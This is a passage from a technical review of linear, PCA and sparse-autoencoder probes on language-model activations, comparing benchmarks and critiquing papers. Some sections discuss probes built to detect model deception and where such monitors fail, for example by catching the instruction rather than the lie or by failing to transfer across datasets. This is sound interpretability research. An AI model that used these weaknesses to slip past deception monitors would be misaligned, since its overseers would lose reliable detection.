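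That is a good reason to suppress most components, but variance is a poor guide to which ones to keep. The ridge probe that best changed the model's answers had a variance of 3.83 along its direction, and it largely ignored the top component, whose variance was 25,570. In a small transformer trained on sequences from a three-state random process, low-variance directions carried information that held up on new data. The unpenalised probe's held-out error was about a tenth of the ridge probe's, so removing those directions entirely could have discarded useful information.

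A concept can also be missing from the top components of a language model's activations. *Fresh in memory* (2025) trained probes to tell which of two fine-tuning stages a piece of material came from. A linear probe could do this, but the two groups overlapped completely on the first two components. Those two components together held less than 13% of the variance, and the first ten held less than 30%, so a PCA-logistic probe with a small *m* would have used only a minor part of the variance in the activations.

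The same concept can be in the top components on one dataset and not on another. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) projected LLaMA-3.1-8B's activations onto two components. True and false statements about cities were almost linearly separable by layer 14. The separation collapsed for open-domain claims, and the paper attributes this to variation in wording and syntax. City statements all follow one template, so little besides their truth varies. A value of *m* chosen on templated sentences may be too small for ordinary text.

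### How many components does deception need?

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, measured AUC as a function of *m* in four sizes of Gemma 3. The data were answers to 1,000 factual questions, each asked once with a system prompt to be honest and once with a prompt to answer falsely. The last row gives the results for the logistic probe on the full activation, at each model's best layer.

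| Components | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.977 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 20 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.998 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| All | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Every probe in the table is a single direction when mapped back to the original space. The signal lost by keeping only one component therefore doesn't support Kumar's conclusion that deception is not a single direction. Kumar states the single-direction hypothesis as the claim that some *w* and *b* give the probability of deception through the logistic function. On this dataset, the full logistic probe is such a *w*, and it separates the classes almost perfectly. A non-linear classifier scored between 0.998 and 1.000, which leaves nothing for extra dimensions to explain.

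A simpler explanation is that the direction of greatest variance isn't the one that separates the classes. In the two-coordinate example, the probe also improves from 0.62 with one component to 0.98 with two, even though the classes differ only by a shift along one line. The number of components a probe needs depends on how the concept's direction is spread over the components, not on how many dimensions the concept has.

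Kumar also ran a permutation test, which found no significant components. The test applies PCA to the differences between paired activations and compares the variances with those after randomly flipping the signs of the differences. Flipping signs doesn't change the variance around zero, but it moves the average difference towards zero, so centring removes less of that variance. If the test flips whole vectors and centres them, as PCA normally does, the flipped data will have about as much variance as the real data or more, even when every pair differs along the same direction. Kumar's reported ratios fit this, with the top component's variance between 0.798 and 1.000 times the test's threshold. The null result therefore shows little about how deception is represented.

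Kumar has better evidence that no single direction covers all kinds of deception, because probes trained on one deception dataset often failed on another. This evidence doesn't depend on the number of components. The "deception" in the table is also narrower than the word suggests. In 29% to 41% of the examples labeled deceptive, the model may have answered correctly despite being instructed to deceive. At the two model sizes Kumar checked, the probe detected these examples about as well as the successful lies, so it seems to detect the instruction.

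### Mean-difference probes barely notice

Yao and colleagues compared mean-difference probes on 64 components with the same probes on full activations, and the AUCs differed by less than one percentage point across models and layers. There is a simple reason to expect this. With balanced classes, the gap between the class averages along component *j* can't exceed 2√λ_*j*, because the gap itself contributes to the variance. A low-variance component can therefore hold only a small part of Δμ, and dropping it hardly turns the direction. (With *m* = 1 the two-coordinate example still falls from 0.92 to 0.62, but there the dropped component isn't small.)

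Logistic regression can put a large weight on a component with a small variance if the classes barely overlap there. For example, in Kazei's refusal data, the mean difference lay almost entirely in the plane of the top two components, but the logistic direction did not, and the angle between the two directions was 63°.

This weakens Yao and colleagues' case for using 64 components throughout. They argue that later components would add little to logistic probes because they added little to mean-difference probes and because the 64th component holds well under 1% of the variance. But the mean-difference method cannot put much weight on later components, so it is a poor test of whether they are useful. Thousands of components that each hold a small fraction of a percent of the variance can also hold a large share of it together. Kumar's table is more direct evidence, since 50 components came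 within 0.005 of the full logistic probe at every model size, though on a very easy task.

Yao and colleagues found that, within the 64 components, logistic regression usually separated rhetorical questions from sincere ones better than the mean difference did. They used last-token activations from Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. On questions from Twitter, the logistic AUC was around 0.85 to 0.9, against about 0.8 for the mean difference in the deeper layers. On Reddit the advantage was small. The Twitter training set had 3,200 questions and the Reddit one only 384, so the larger advantage on Twitter may come from the amount of data rather than the kind of question.

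The two directions had similar AUCs but often ranked individual questions very differently. The cosine between them was mostly below 0.7 on Twitter and about 0.5 on Reddit. When each direction was used to pick the most rhetorical fifth of the questions, the two sets had a Jaccard overlap (shared items divided by all items in either set) of only about 0.25. A linear support vector machine, by contrast, gave almost the same direction as logistic regression.

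Training on one site and testing on the other still gave AUCs of about 0.7 to 0.8, but the directions from the two sites had cosines of only 0.2 to 0.4. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has several directions for rhetorical questions. The examples partly support this interpretation: the Reddit mean difference gave higher scores to long argumentative passages, and the Twitter one to short, abrupt questions. But PCA may explain part of the low cosines, because they computed components separately for each dataset and a probe can have no weight outside its own dataset's 64 components.

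### Choosing the components from other data

PCA on the training set keeps whatever varies most in it, including its topic and format. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) computed the components from role-played characters' answers instead. They prompted Llama 3.2-3B to play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker, plus a default assistant. They averaged the activations over each character's answers and ran PCA on the averages. Then they projected ordinary datasets onto the top three components and trained logistic probes on those three numbers. They did the same for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

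The first component cleanly separated the harmful characters from the harmless ones. PCA could find this separation without labels because the researchers picked the characters to contrast, and averaging over many answers removes much of the other variation. Most of the remaining variation is the difference between the two groups, so the first component should lie close to their mean difference. Both directions transferred to the test datasets without further training.

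Mahadik and Skapars trained probes on each of five deception and five sycophancy datasets in turn. Probes on the persona coordinates had a higher AUC than logistic probes on raw activations for most pairs of different training and test datasets. The largest gains came where the raw probes transferred worst. When the training and test data came from the same dataset, the projection sometimes lowered the AUC, as one would expect after discarding all but three dimensions.

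Any large reduction in dimensions might help here, though. The training sets had between 84 and 599 texts, far fewer than the number of dimensions, so a raw probe could easily fit quirks of its dataset. Mahadik and Skapars therefore included two controls, a random subspace and PCA on the dataset itself. They plot both next to the persona coordinates but don't state the persona coordinates' average advantage over either in the text. In the comparisons for single behaviours, the random subspace had only one dimension, which makes it a weak control for a three-coordinate probe. Dataset PCA is the more informative comparison because it also reduces the dimensions but derives them from the training data.

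## How sparse-feature probes are built and what they lose

Like PCA, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts an activation into new coordinates before a probe reads it. The SAE usually has many more coordinates than the activation's *d* dimensions, and only a small share of them are nonzero on any one token. A sparse-feature probe works well only if a few of these coordinates track the concept.

### The encoder and the decoder

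The encoder turns an activation *x* into a vector of features *f*, and the decoder turns *f* back into an approximation of *x*:

*f* = *g*(*W*_enc(*x* − *b*_dec) + *b*_enc),

*x̂* = *W*_dec *f* + *b*_dec.

*W*_enc has one row per feature, and *W*_dec has one column per feature. The function *g* sets most entries to zero. The SAE's width is its number of features, and L0 is the average number of features active on a token.

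This stage uses no labels. In the simplest version, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + β(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

on average over a very large number of activations. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second pushes features towards zero. With the function ReLU, *g* replaces negative entries with zero. JumpReLU also removes entries below a learned threshold. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest entries on each token and needs no β term.

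With ReLU, a feature is a linear score with values below zero set to zero. A probe with *k* = 1 is therefore close to a linear probe whose direction came from unlabelled data. The cut-off can lose ranking information, because all the texts that score below zero become tied. Suppose a feature is zero on every negative text and on 30% of the positives. Its AUC is 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85, even if the score before the cut-off ranked every text correctly.

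A probe on several features computes *v*₁*f*₁ + … + *v*ₖ*f*ₖ + *c*. Unlike a PCA-logistic probe, it usually doesn't reduce to one direction in the original activation space, because different texts activate different features. Its boundary can bend, so in principle it can separate classes that no linear probe on the raw activations could separate.

### Choosing *k* features

Kantamneni and colleagues built their probes in four steps. They encoded the training activations, and for each feature *i* they computed

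*D*ᵢ = |average of *f*ᵢ over positive texts − average of *f*ᵢ over negative texts|.

They kept the *k* features with the largest *D*ᵢ and fitted logistic regression to them with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty can set weights to exactly zero, so the probe may use fewer than *k* features. They chose the penalty's strength from ten values by validation.

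The selection rule is the mean difference, computed on features instead of raw coordinates. Like the mean-difference probe, it depends on scale. Suppose an SAE has four features, the training set has four positive and four negative texts, and *k* = 2.

| Feature | Values on positives | Values on negatives | *D* | *D* / standard deviation | AUC alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40, 52, 46, 58 | 38, 50, 44, 48 | 4.0 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
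| 2 | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.5 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 6, 6, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3.0 | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1.96 | 1.00 |

The rule selects features 1 and 3. The best possible weights on those two give an AUC of 0.875, although feature 2 or feature 4 alone would separate the classes perfectly. Feature 1 is selected because its values are large, so a small relative change produces a big difference. Dividing each *D* by the feature's standard deviation over all eight texts would select features 4 and 2, and is equivalent to ranking features by their correlation with the label. A larger *k* also helps, because it can include useful features that rank lower.

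### Should a few features be enough?

The argument for sparse-feature probes is that they should need fewer labels. A logistic probe on raw activations has to estimate thousands of weights. If an SAE has already found the concepts that a model uses, a probe needs only the few features that match the label, so it is less likely to overfit. Kantamneni and colleagues expected this to help most where data were scarce or corrupted, but acknowledged that even a model's "true" features might give only a mild advantage.

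Labels are still needed to find the right features, though. Suppose 131,072 features have nothing to do with the concept and all have standard deviation σ. With *n* texts split evenly between the classes, the standard error of each difference is 2σ/√*n*, and the largest difference among that many features is typically about 4.6 standard errors. This is 0.29σ with 1,024 texts and 0.92σ with 100. A useful feature has to exceed that gap to be fairly sure of ranking first. (The calculation treats the features as independent and their averages as Gaussian, which is crude for features that are rarely active.)

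The encoder may also discard information about the label, which no classifier on *f* can then recover. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, not to predict any particular label, so a concept that is rare or changes the activation only slightly may get no feature of its own.

Other concepts are spread across several features. In feature splitting, the SAE has separate features for different breeds of dog, for example, but none for dogs in general. In feature absorption, a general dog feature exists but fails to activate on some breeds because a narrower feature activates instead. A probe that uses only a small number *k* of features then misses some dogs.

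Single features vary widely in how well they classify real data. For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the best feature among the 128 with the largest *D*. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.999, but the best feature for recognising questions about belief states had an AUC of only 0.638. The best feature for identifying whether a historical figure was male had an AUC of 0.892 and was described as representing references to women. A probe can give such a feature a negative weight, but the SAE seems to have had no equally good feature for men.

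*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of activations and works out when ReLU features could represent it. The convex hull of a set is the smallest region that contains it and has no dents or holes. For a finite set of texts, one feature can separate the concept exactly when the hulls of the positive and negative examples don't overlap, which is also the condition for a linear probe to separate them perfectly.

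A group of features that must all be active together can separate a concept that a single feature cannot, as long as no negative example lies inside the convex hull of the positives. Suppose activations have one coordinate, with positives at 1 and negatives at 0 and 2. A feature active above 0.5 and another active below 1.5 are active together only on the positives. If the positives are instead at 0 and 2 and the negatives at 1, no such group works, because any interval that contains 0 and 2 also contains 1.

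A sparse-feature probe doesn't have this second limit, because it adds up features instead of requiring all of them to be active. It can solve the second case with two positively weighted features, one active below 0.5 and the other active above 1.5. A linear probe on the raw coordinate fails in both cases.

These results concern what some choice of encoder weights could do. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that training finds those weights. A probe on an existing SAE needs training to have found them, which is the harder condition to meet.

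### The effects of *k*, L0, width and architecture

Kantamneni and colleagues measured how the SAE's settings affect the probe. They used every SAE for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B in Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs. For each SAE, they trained probes with a range of values of *k* on all 113 datasets, with 1,024 training texts, and averaged the test AUCs.

On almost every dataset, the AUC kept rising as *k*, the number of features in the probe, went from 1 to 512. On a few datasets it jumped suddenly at one value of *k*, as expected if a single important feature entered there. On most it rose smoothly, which suggests that the relevant information was spread over many features. The smooth rise doesn't prove that the SAE split the concept into several features, because extra features can also add weak clues that only correlate with the label.

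Larger L0 also helped. An SAE with more features active on each token can usually preserve more of the activation, but its description is harder to read, and readability is the main attraction of SAEs. The average AUC fell slightly as width increased, but the slope was close to zero. A wider SAE has room for more concepts and can also split them more finely, but the averages can't show whether these two effects cancelled out.

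For their main experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues kept the SAEs with the largest L0 at widths of about 16,000, 131,000 and one million. They used *k* = 16 for interpretability and *k* = 128 for accuracy. Even with these settings, the average SAE probe was less accurate than ordinary logistic regression.

Kantamneni and colleagues then compared eight SAE architectures, from the original ReLU version of October 2023 to the Matryoshka SAE of December 2024. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested groups of features, each of which must reconstruct the activation without the features outside it, so common, general concepts tend to go into the smallest group. All the SAEs had a width of 16,000 and were applied to layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Because results at a single L0 were noisy, the team took each architecture's best average AUC over several values of L0.

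The newer architectures did slightly better with *k* = 16, though the trend was not statistically significant. With so much noise, the test could have missed a small improvement, but it rules out a large one from two years of work on architectures.

### Tests in which the true features are known

If a sparse-feature probe does badly on a language model, the SAE may have failed to find the right directions, or the model may not represent the concept as a direction at all. Nobody knows the model's true list of features, so we can't easily tell which explanation is right. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) remove the second possibility by generating artificial activations from features they chose.

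Their standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature has a fixed direction of length 1. To produce an activation, the generator selects which features fire, gives each a strength, and adds up their directions, each multiplied by its strength. On average, 34 features fire at once. Some fire often and others very rarely, like words in a language, and random correlations make certain features more likely to fire together. Most features belong to trees in which a child can fire only if its parent does, and at most one child of each parent can fire at a time. For example, "golden retriever" requires "dog" and excludes other breeds.

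Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE on 200 million activations each. All had 4,096 features, deliberately fewer than the true number, because they assume that SAEs for language models are also too narrow. They matched each SAE feature to the true feature with the most similar direction and measured how well it detected that feature. Precision is the share of its activations that were correct. F1 combines precision with recall:

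F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. It suits rare features better than accuracy does, since a detector that never fires has high accuracy on a rare feature but zero recall.

The best SAE, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic probes on the same kind of activations averaged 0.974, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968. Raising L0 increased the SAEs' recall and lowered their precision. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but had poor F1 scores. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well without learning useful features.

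The gap of about 0.09 is not a fair measure of what a sparse-feature probe loses. The logistic probes were trained on 1.6 million labelled activations, with a threshold tuned for each feature to maximise F1. The SAEs used no labels, and a feature counted as active whenever it was above zero. The logistic probes' average also covers the 4,096 most frequent true features, while the SAEs' average covers whichever true features their own features matched. A classifier trained on *k* SAE features could set its own threshold and combine features, so it might recover part of the gap.

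The experiment shows that an SAE can fail even when every concept is a direction by construction. This weakens a common explanation for poor results on language models, that some concepts there are not directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also call their benchmark a lower bound, arguing that an architecture that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. This claim is less certain because they had to guess the number of features, the correlations and the shape of the trees, and real activations may be easier in some respects.

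Overlap between features is one such respect. Each feature's largest absolute cosine with any other feature averaged about 0.15. By the paper's calculation, the average for even ten trillion random directions would be below 0.1 in a model with 6,000 dimensions. Synthetic data can isolate a cause of failure and show how changing one property affects it, but can't establish how often that cause operates in a language model, where concepts may also have curved or more complicated shapes that the generator leaves out.

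### New combinations of features

The logistic probes in SynthSAEBench had an average AUC of 0.9999, so linear probes could detect features there despite the overlap between them. However, the test activations came from the same generator as the training activations. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that linear probes and SAEs both fail when known concepts appear in combinations absent from training.

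The argument depends on the difference between representing a concept linearly and being able to read it linearly. Suppose activations have two dimensions and a model represents three concepts as directions 120° apart. Each text contains two of the concepts in varying amounts, and the label is whether concept 1 is present. In the training set, positive texts contain concepts 1 and 2, and negative texts contain concepts 2 and 3. Their activations fill two neighbouring wedges of the plane, and a straight line along direction 2 separates the wedges perfectly.

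Test texts that pair concepts 1 and 3 fill the remaining wedge, and the line cuts it in half. Every text with more of concept 3 than of concept 1 falls on the wrong side. No line classifies all the texts correctly, because the positives now take up two thirds of the plane.

Sparse coding can still recover the concepts. Instead of passing the activation through a trained encoder once, it solves a separate problem for each activation:

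minimise ½‖*x* − *W*_dec *f*‖² + β(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + …) over *f*.

Here *W*_dec is the dictionary, the table of concept directions. In the example, an activation in the third wedge can be reconstructed from positive amounts of two concepts in only one way, using concepts 1 and 3. The method does not depend on which pairs of concepts occurred in training.

Even when the amounts are correct, the training data have to separate the presence of concept 1 from the absence of concept 3. In this small training set, a probe on the exact amounts could learn "concept 1 minus concept 3", which fits perfectly but fails on the same new texts as before. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' data separate the two. Their label is whether concept 1 exceeds 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some negative examples contain a little of it, and the texts without concept 1 draw on all the other concepts.

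They also cite theory on how many dimensions each approach needs. With *N* concepts of which *r* are active at once, sparse coding needs a number of dimensions proportional to *r* log(*N*/*r*), and linear reading needs about *r*/log *r* times as many. For a million concepts with 100 active, they calculate about 920 dimensions for sparse coding and 20,000 for linear reading. A typical language model has 4,096. The calculation sets the unknown constants in the formulas to 1, so it shows how the requirements grow but not whether a given model has enough dimensions.

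The difficulty also depends on the label. In SynthSAEBench, a feature usually has a strength of around 4 to 5 when it fires. By a rough calculation, overlap with the other active features adds noise of about 1 to a projection onto the feature's direction, so it is easy to tell whether the feature is present. One of Barin-Pacela and colleagues' settings has 100 concepts, ten of them active, in 47 dimensions, and the same calculation gives noise of about 0.25. Their label splits a scale from 0 to 1 in the middle, so many texts lie close enough to the boundary for that noise to push them across it.

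Sparse coding with the true dictionary classified the new combinations with an accuracy of about 0.97 for every number of concepts from 50 to 10,000. With a learned dictionary and up to 500 concepts, its accuracy was 0.92, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe. With many more concepts, it was less accurate than the linear probe because the learned directions were wrong. SAE features had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

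Barin-Pacela and colleagues then kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with sparse coding. This hardly helped, so they blame the dictionary more than the encoder. More training data quickly improved the dictionaries they learned by sparse coding but did not close the gap for SAEs.

Sparse coding can succeed on new combinations of concepts if few concepts are active, there are enough dimensions, and the dictionary is close to correct. In a language model, nobody can directly check whether the dictionary is close to correct. Sparse coding also takes more computation than an SAE encoder, often a hundred or more updates per activation instead of one pass. This matters for a monitor that has to run with little compute.

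The gains on real activations were small. Across eight text-classification datasets with Gemma-2-2B, probes on learned sparse codes averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for raw activations. All eight tests used data like the training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found no public natural-language benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts, so their main claim remains untested on language models.

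### When one direction dominates

In many language models, a few activation coordinates take enormous values on certain tokens, which can also spoil an SAE's dictionary. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that these values caused the first principal component to hold between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models they studied.

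A linear probe can give such a direction almost no weight, as the ridge probe for birth years did. An SAE has to reconstruct it accurately, because the training loss counts every squared error, and an error along the dominant direction increases that loss greatly.

The usual measure of reconstruction then becomes misleading. If the first component holds 99% of the variance and an SAE reconstructs it perfectly, the SAE can miss 30% of everything else and still explain 99.7% of the total. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. A probe for a concept that lies outside that component can use only the part of this variance that the SAE captures.

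The dominant direction also affects which features the SAE learns. A TopK SAE can reconstruct it with one feature that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. Both give the same loss, so SAEs that start from different random weights end up with different sets of features. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. On average, 6.4% of the top 50 had a close match in an SAE from another training run. Adding a β term to the TopK loss, which penalizes the cancelling solution, raised that share to 94.9% with almost no change in reconstruction error.

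Those 50 features are the ones that matter most to the model's predictions, not the ones a probe would select for a given label. But features with large values also cause problems for the unscaled ranking. If the classes differ slightly in the amount along the dominant direction, perhaps because their texts differ in length, the features that reconstruct that direction could take places in the top *k*, as feature 1 did in the toy example.

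Delisle and Tan propose removing the first component before training the SAE and adding it back to the output. This cut the error outside that component by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models they tested. Saraswatula and Klindt, whom they cite, found that rescaling the principal components to equal variance improved the accuracy of sparse-feature probes for both ReLU and TopK SAEs, even though it made reconstruction worse.

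How much this matters depends on the model and the tokens the probe reads. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text reduced the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, so a probe on the last token should mostly avoid the problem, although it may still have harmed the SAE's training. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7%. Gemma-2-9B, which Kantamneni and colleagues used for their main results, had the smallest share of the ten models at 70%, and 92% of its top 50 features recurred between training runs. The dominant direction is therefore unlikely to explain much of the SAE probes' poor results on that model.

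## Comparisons across many datasets with ample labels

On a single dataset, a quirk of the texts can determine which probe performs best. Surveys over many datasets can average out quirks that differ between datasets. They can't average out a quirk of the survey's design, such as always reading the last token, because it affects every dataset.

### Five ordinary probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues took most of their 113 yes-or-no datasets from earlier research and public data sites. In some, the label is a fact about the subject of the text, such as whether a historical figure was a politician. In others, it is whether a message is spam, whether a tweet is happy, or whether one sentence follows from another. Prompts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long. Every test set has at least 100 examples, and the average is 1,945.

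In what they call standard conditions, the classes were balanced and each probe had 1,024 training examples, or as many as the dataset contained. A fifth of these served as validation data. All probes read the last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The team compared five ordinary methods:

- logistic regression with an L2 penalty
- PCA followed by logistic regression without a penalty, on at most 100 components
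- *k*-nearest neighbours, which labels a text by the labels of the most similar training texts
- XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees
- a small neural network with one to three hidden layers

Each method was tried with ten settings, and the one with the highest validation AUC was used. Logistic regression most often had the highest test AUC. The last three methods can all draw curved boundaries, but on these datasets the extra flexibility seems to have hurt more through overfitting than it helped.

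The PCA result is harder to interpret because the PCA-logistic probe differed from the logistic probe in two ways. It dropped the components after the hundredth, and it had no penalty on the weights of those it kept. With up to 100 weights and about 820 examples left for fitting, some overfitting is likely. A penalty might have improved its results, so the survey doesn't isolate the effect of reducing dimensions.

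The team didn't test a mean-difference probe and used differences between class averages only to pick SAE features. A logistic probe with a strong enough penalty approaches the mean difference, and their ten penalties covered ten orders of magnitude, so the logistic results may include some directions close to it. How close depends on the scale of the activations. The survey doesn't show whether a plain mean difference would have performed best.

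For 46 of the datasets, the paper lists test AUCs for individual probes. (The text speaks of 60, but the table has 46 rows, and the win rates in the text are also multiples of 1/46.) Five of them show the range of results for the logistic probe and for a sparse-feature probe with *k* = 128, both reading the last token:

| What the probe has to detect | Logistic probe | Sparse-feature probe |
|---|---|---|
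| The phrase "living room" | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Headlines about Iran | 0.991 | 0.947 |
| Two sentences with the same meaning | 0.891 | 0.823 |
| True commonsense statements | 0.695 | 0.708 |
| Medical texts on digestive diseases | 0.618 | 0.563 |

This sparse-feature probe beat the logistic probe on only one of the 46 datasets, commonsense. On nine others, the two probes' scores are equal to three decimal places.

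Many of the datasets are so easy that good and very good probes score almost the same. The logistic probe had an AUC of at least 0.995 on 19 of the 46, and its average lead on those was under 0.002. On the other 27, its average lead was 0.025. The average over all 46 therefore understates the difference to expect on a hard task.

### The quiver test

If a researcher trains many sparse-feature probes and reports the one with the highest test score, that score tends to overstate the probe's true performance, even if all the probes are equally good. With six equally good probes whose test AUCs have independent errors of 0.01, the highest AUC will exceed the true value by about 0.013 on average.

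Kantamneni and colleagues designed a test to avoid this, which they call the "quiver of arrows". The quiver is the set of methods that someone has available for a dataset. The test goes as follows:

1. Fit every ordinary method, choose the one with the highest validation AUC, and record its test AUC.
2. Add the sparse-feature probes to the set and choose again by validation AUC.
3. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

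The difference is zero unless a sparse-feature probe has the best validation score, in which case it can be positive or negative. For example, suppose logistic regression has a validation AUC of 0.910 and a test AUC of 0.905, while a sparse-feature probe has 0.915 and 0.890. Choosing by validation AUC from the ordinary methods alone gives a test AUC of 0.905. Adding the sparse-feature probe to the options lowers the test AUC by 0.015, to 0.890.

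The team chose a sparse-feature probe on 14 of the 113 datasets based on validation scores, and the average test AUC fell slightly. This can happen because validation scores are noisy. An AUC of about 0.9 measured on 205 balanced texts has a standard error of roughly 0.02, which is larger than many of the gaps between methods. The team also broke ties in favour of sparse-feature probes, so some of the 14 may be easy datasets where several methods had perfect validation scores.

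The test measures whether adding sparse-feature probes to an existing set of tools helps. This is a demanding standard, because a new method exactly as good as logistic regression would bring little or no improvement. The sparse-feature probes also came in several versions, with different SAE widths and values of *k*, which gave them more chances to do well on validation by luck and then score lower on the test set. The team acknowledges this disadvantage, but when they compared test AUCs directly, without the quiver, the sparse-feature probes still did worse than the other methods.

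The main experiments were repeated on Llama-3.1-8B, using activations from layer 16 and a single TopK SAE with an L0 of 55. Sparse-feature probes again had no overall advantage, though they did clearly better on a few datasets, which had not happened with Gemma. The low L0 may have hurt their performance, since sparse-feature probes in the Gemma experiments did better with a larger L0.

### Five hundred concepts written to order

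*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a different set of methods on many more concepts, and the mean difference had the highest average. This is the benchmark in which the first principal component did so badly. Half of the work concerns steering, and the other half concerns detecting whether a concept is present in a text.

The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists SAE features with descriptions written by language models. The team drew 500 descriptions for each of four layers in instruction-tuned models: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Typical descriptions are "Biographical information about a person" and "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts".

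GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts by answering instructions while working the concept into each answer. The negatives were Gemma's ordinary answers to other instructions. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of them positive, and about 72 evaluation texts. The evaluation set also included hard negatives, in which GPT-4o-mini used a related word in a different sense. For mathematical roots, a hard negative could be about the roots of a tree.

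These labels are easy to generate and consistent, but the training classes differ in more than the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the positives and Gemma wrote all the negatives. The positives for a programming concept also answered programming instructions, while only 15% of the negatives did. A probe could therefore learn to recognise the genre or which model wrote the text, instead of the concept. The hard negatives reveal this, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them too. So the benchmark partly measures how well each method avoids these shortcuts, which is different from how well it would find the concept without them.

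All the methods score single tokens. The mean-difference probe computes its two class averages over all the tokens in the training texts. The linear probe is a logistic probe trained to predict whether each token comes from a positive text. Wu and colleagues describe the pooling of token scores as the maximum over tokens in their account of the task, but as the mean in their results.

If the test scored averages over tokens, the mean-difference probe had a small advantage, because its direction also comes from averages over tokens. The linear probe had to fit labels for single tokens, and most tokens in a positive text have little to do with the concept.

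These are the average AUCs:

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.869 |
| Asking GPT-4o-mini | 0.929 | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 |
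| Word counts | 0.914 | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.934 | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.854 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.742 | 0.809 | 0.572 | 0.725 |
| SAE feature chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 |
| First principal component of positives | 0.652 | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.559 | 0.622 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | 0.440 | 0.375 | 0.508 | 0.383 |
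| Input × gradient | 0.246 | 0.243 | 0.217 | 0.193 | 0.330 |

ReFT-r1, the team's own method, learns one direction for both detecting and steering. The supervised steering vector is trained only to steer. Linear artificial tomography takes the first principal component of differences between random pairs of activations. The last two methods trace a classifier's output back to individual tokens.

The mean difference has the highest average, but it isn't the best method at any of the four sites. Its average is 0.002 above the linear probe's, and it is ahead of the linear probe at two sites, level at one and behind at one, so the two look tied. A paired *t*-test found no significant difference among the top three methods.

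The mean difference did better than the linear probe when positives were rare. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negatives to each evaluation set, so that only about 1% of the texts were positive, and measured F1 at the threshold that maximised it. The mean difference averaged about 0.75 over the four sites, compared with about 0.69 for the linear probe, and scored higher at every site. The two probes seem to rank texts equally well overall, but the linear probe has more negatives among its highest scores.

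A logistic regression on word counts, which uses no activations, scored 0.914, within 0.03 of the best probe. Most of these concepts can therefore be detected from vocabulary, and the benchmark provides little evidence about concepts that depend on what a text means as a whole.

### Two ways to choose an SAE feature

The two SAE rows in the table use the same SAEs. For the lower row, the team used the feature whose description had supplied the concept, which requires no labels. This method averaged 0.695, lower than one might expect given that every concept began as the description of a feature.

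For the upper row, they took each SAE feature's largest value in each text, calculated the AUC of those values on the 144 training texts, and kept the feature with the highest AUC. This raised the average to 0.917.

Choosing a different feature raised the SAE score by 0.222, to within 0.025 of the mean difference. Most of the poor result in the lower row comes from descriptions that don't match what the features do, as Wu and colleagues partly acknowledge. Comparing the SAE score of 0.695 with the mean difference's 0.942 means comparing a method that used no labels with one that used 144.

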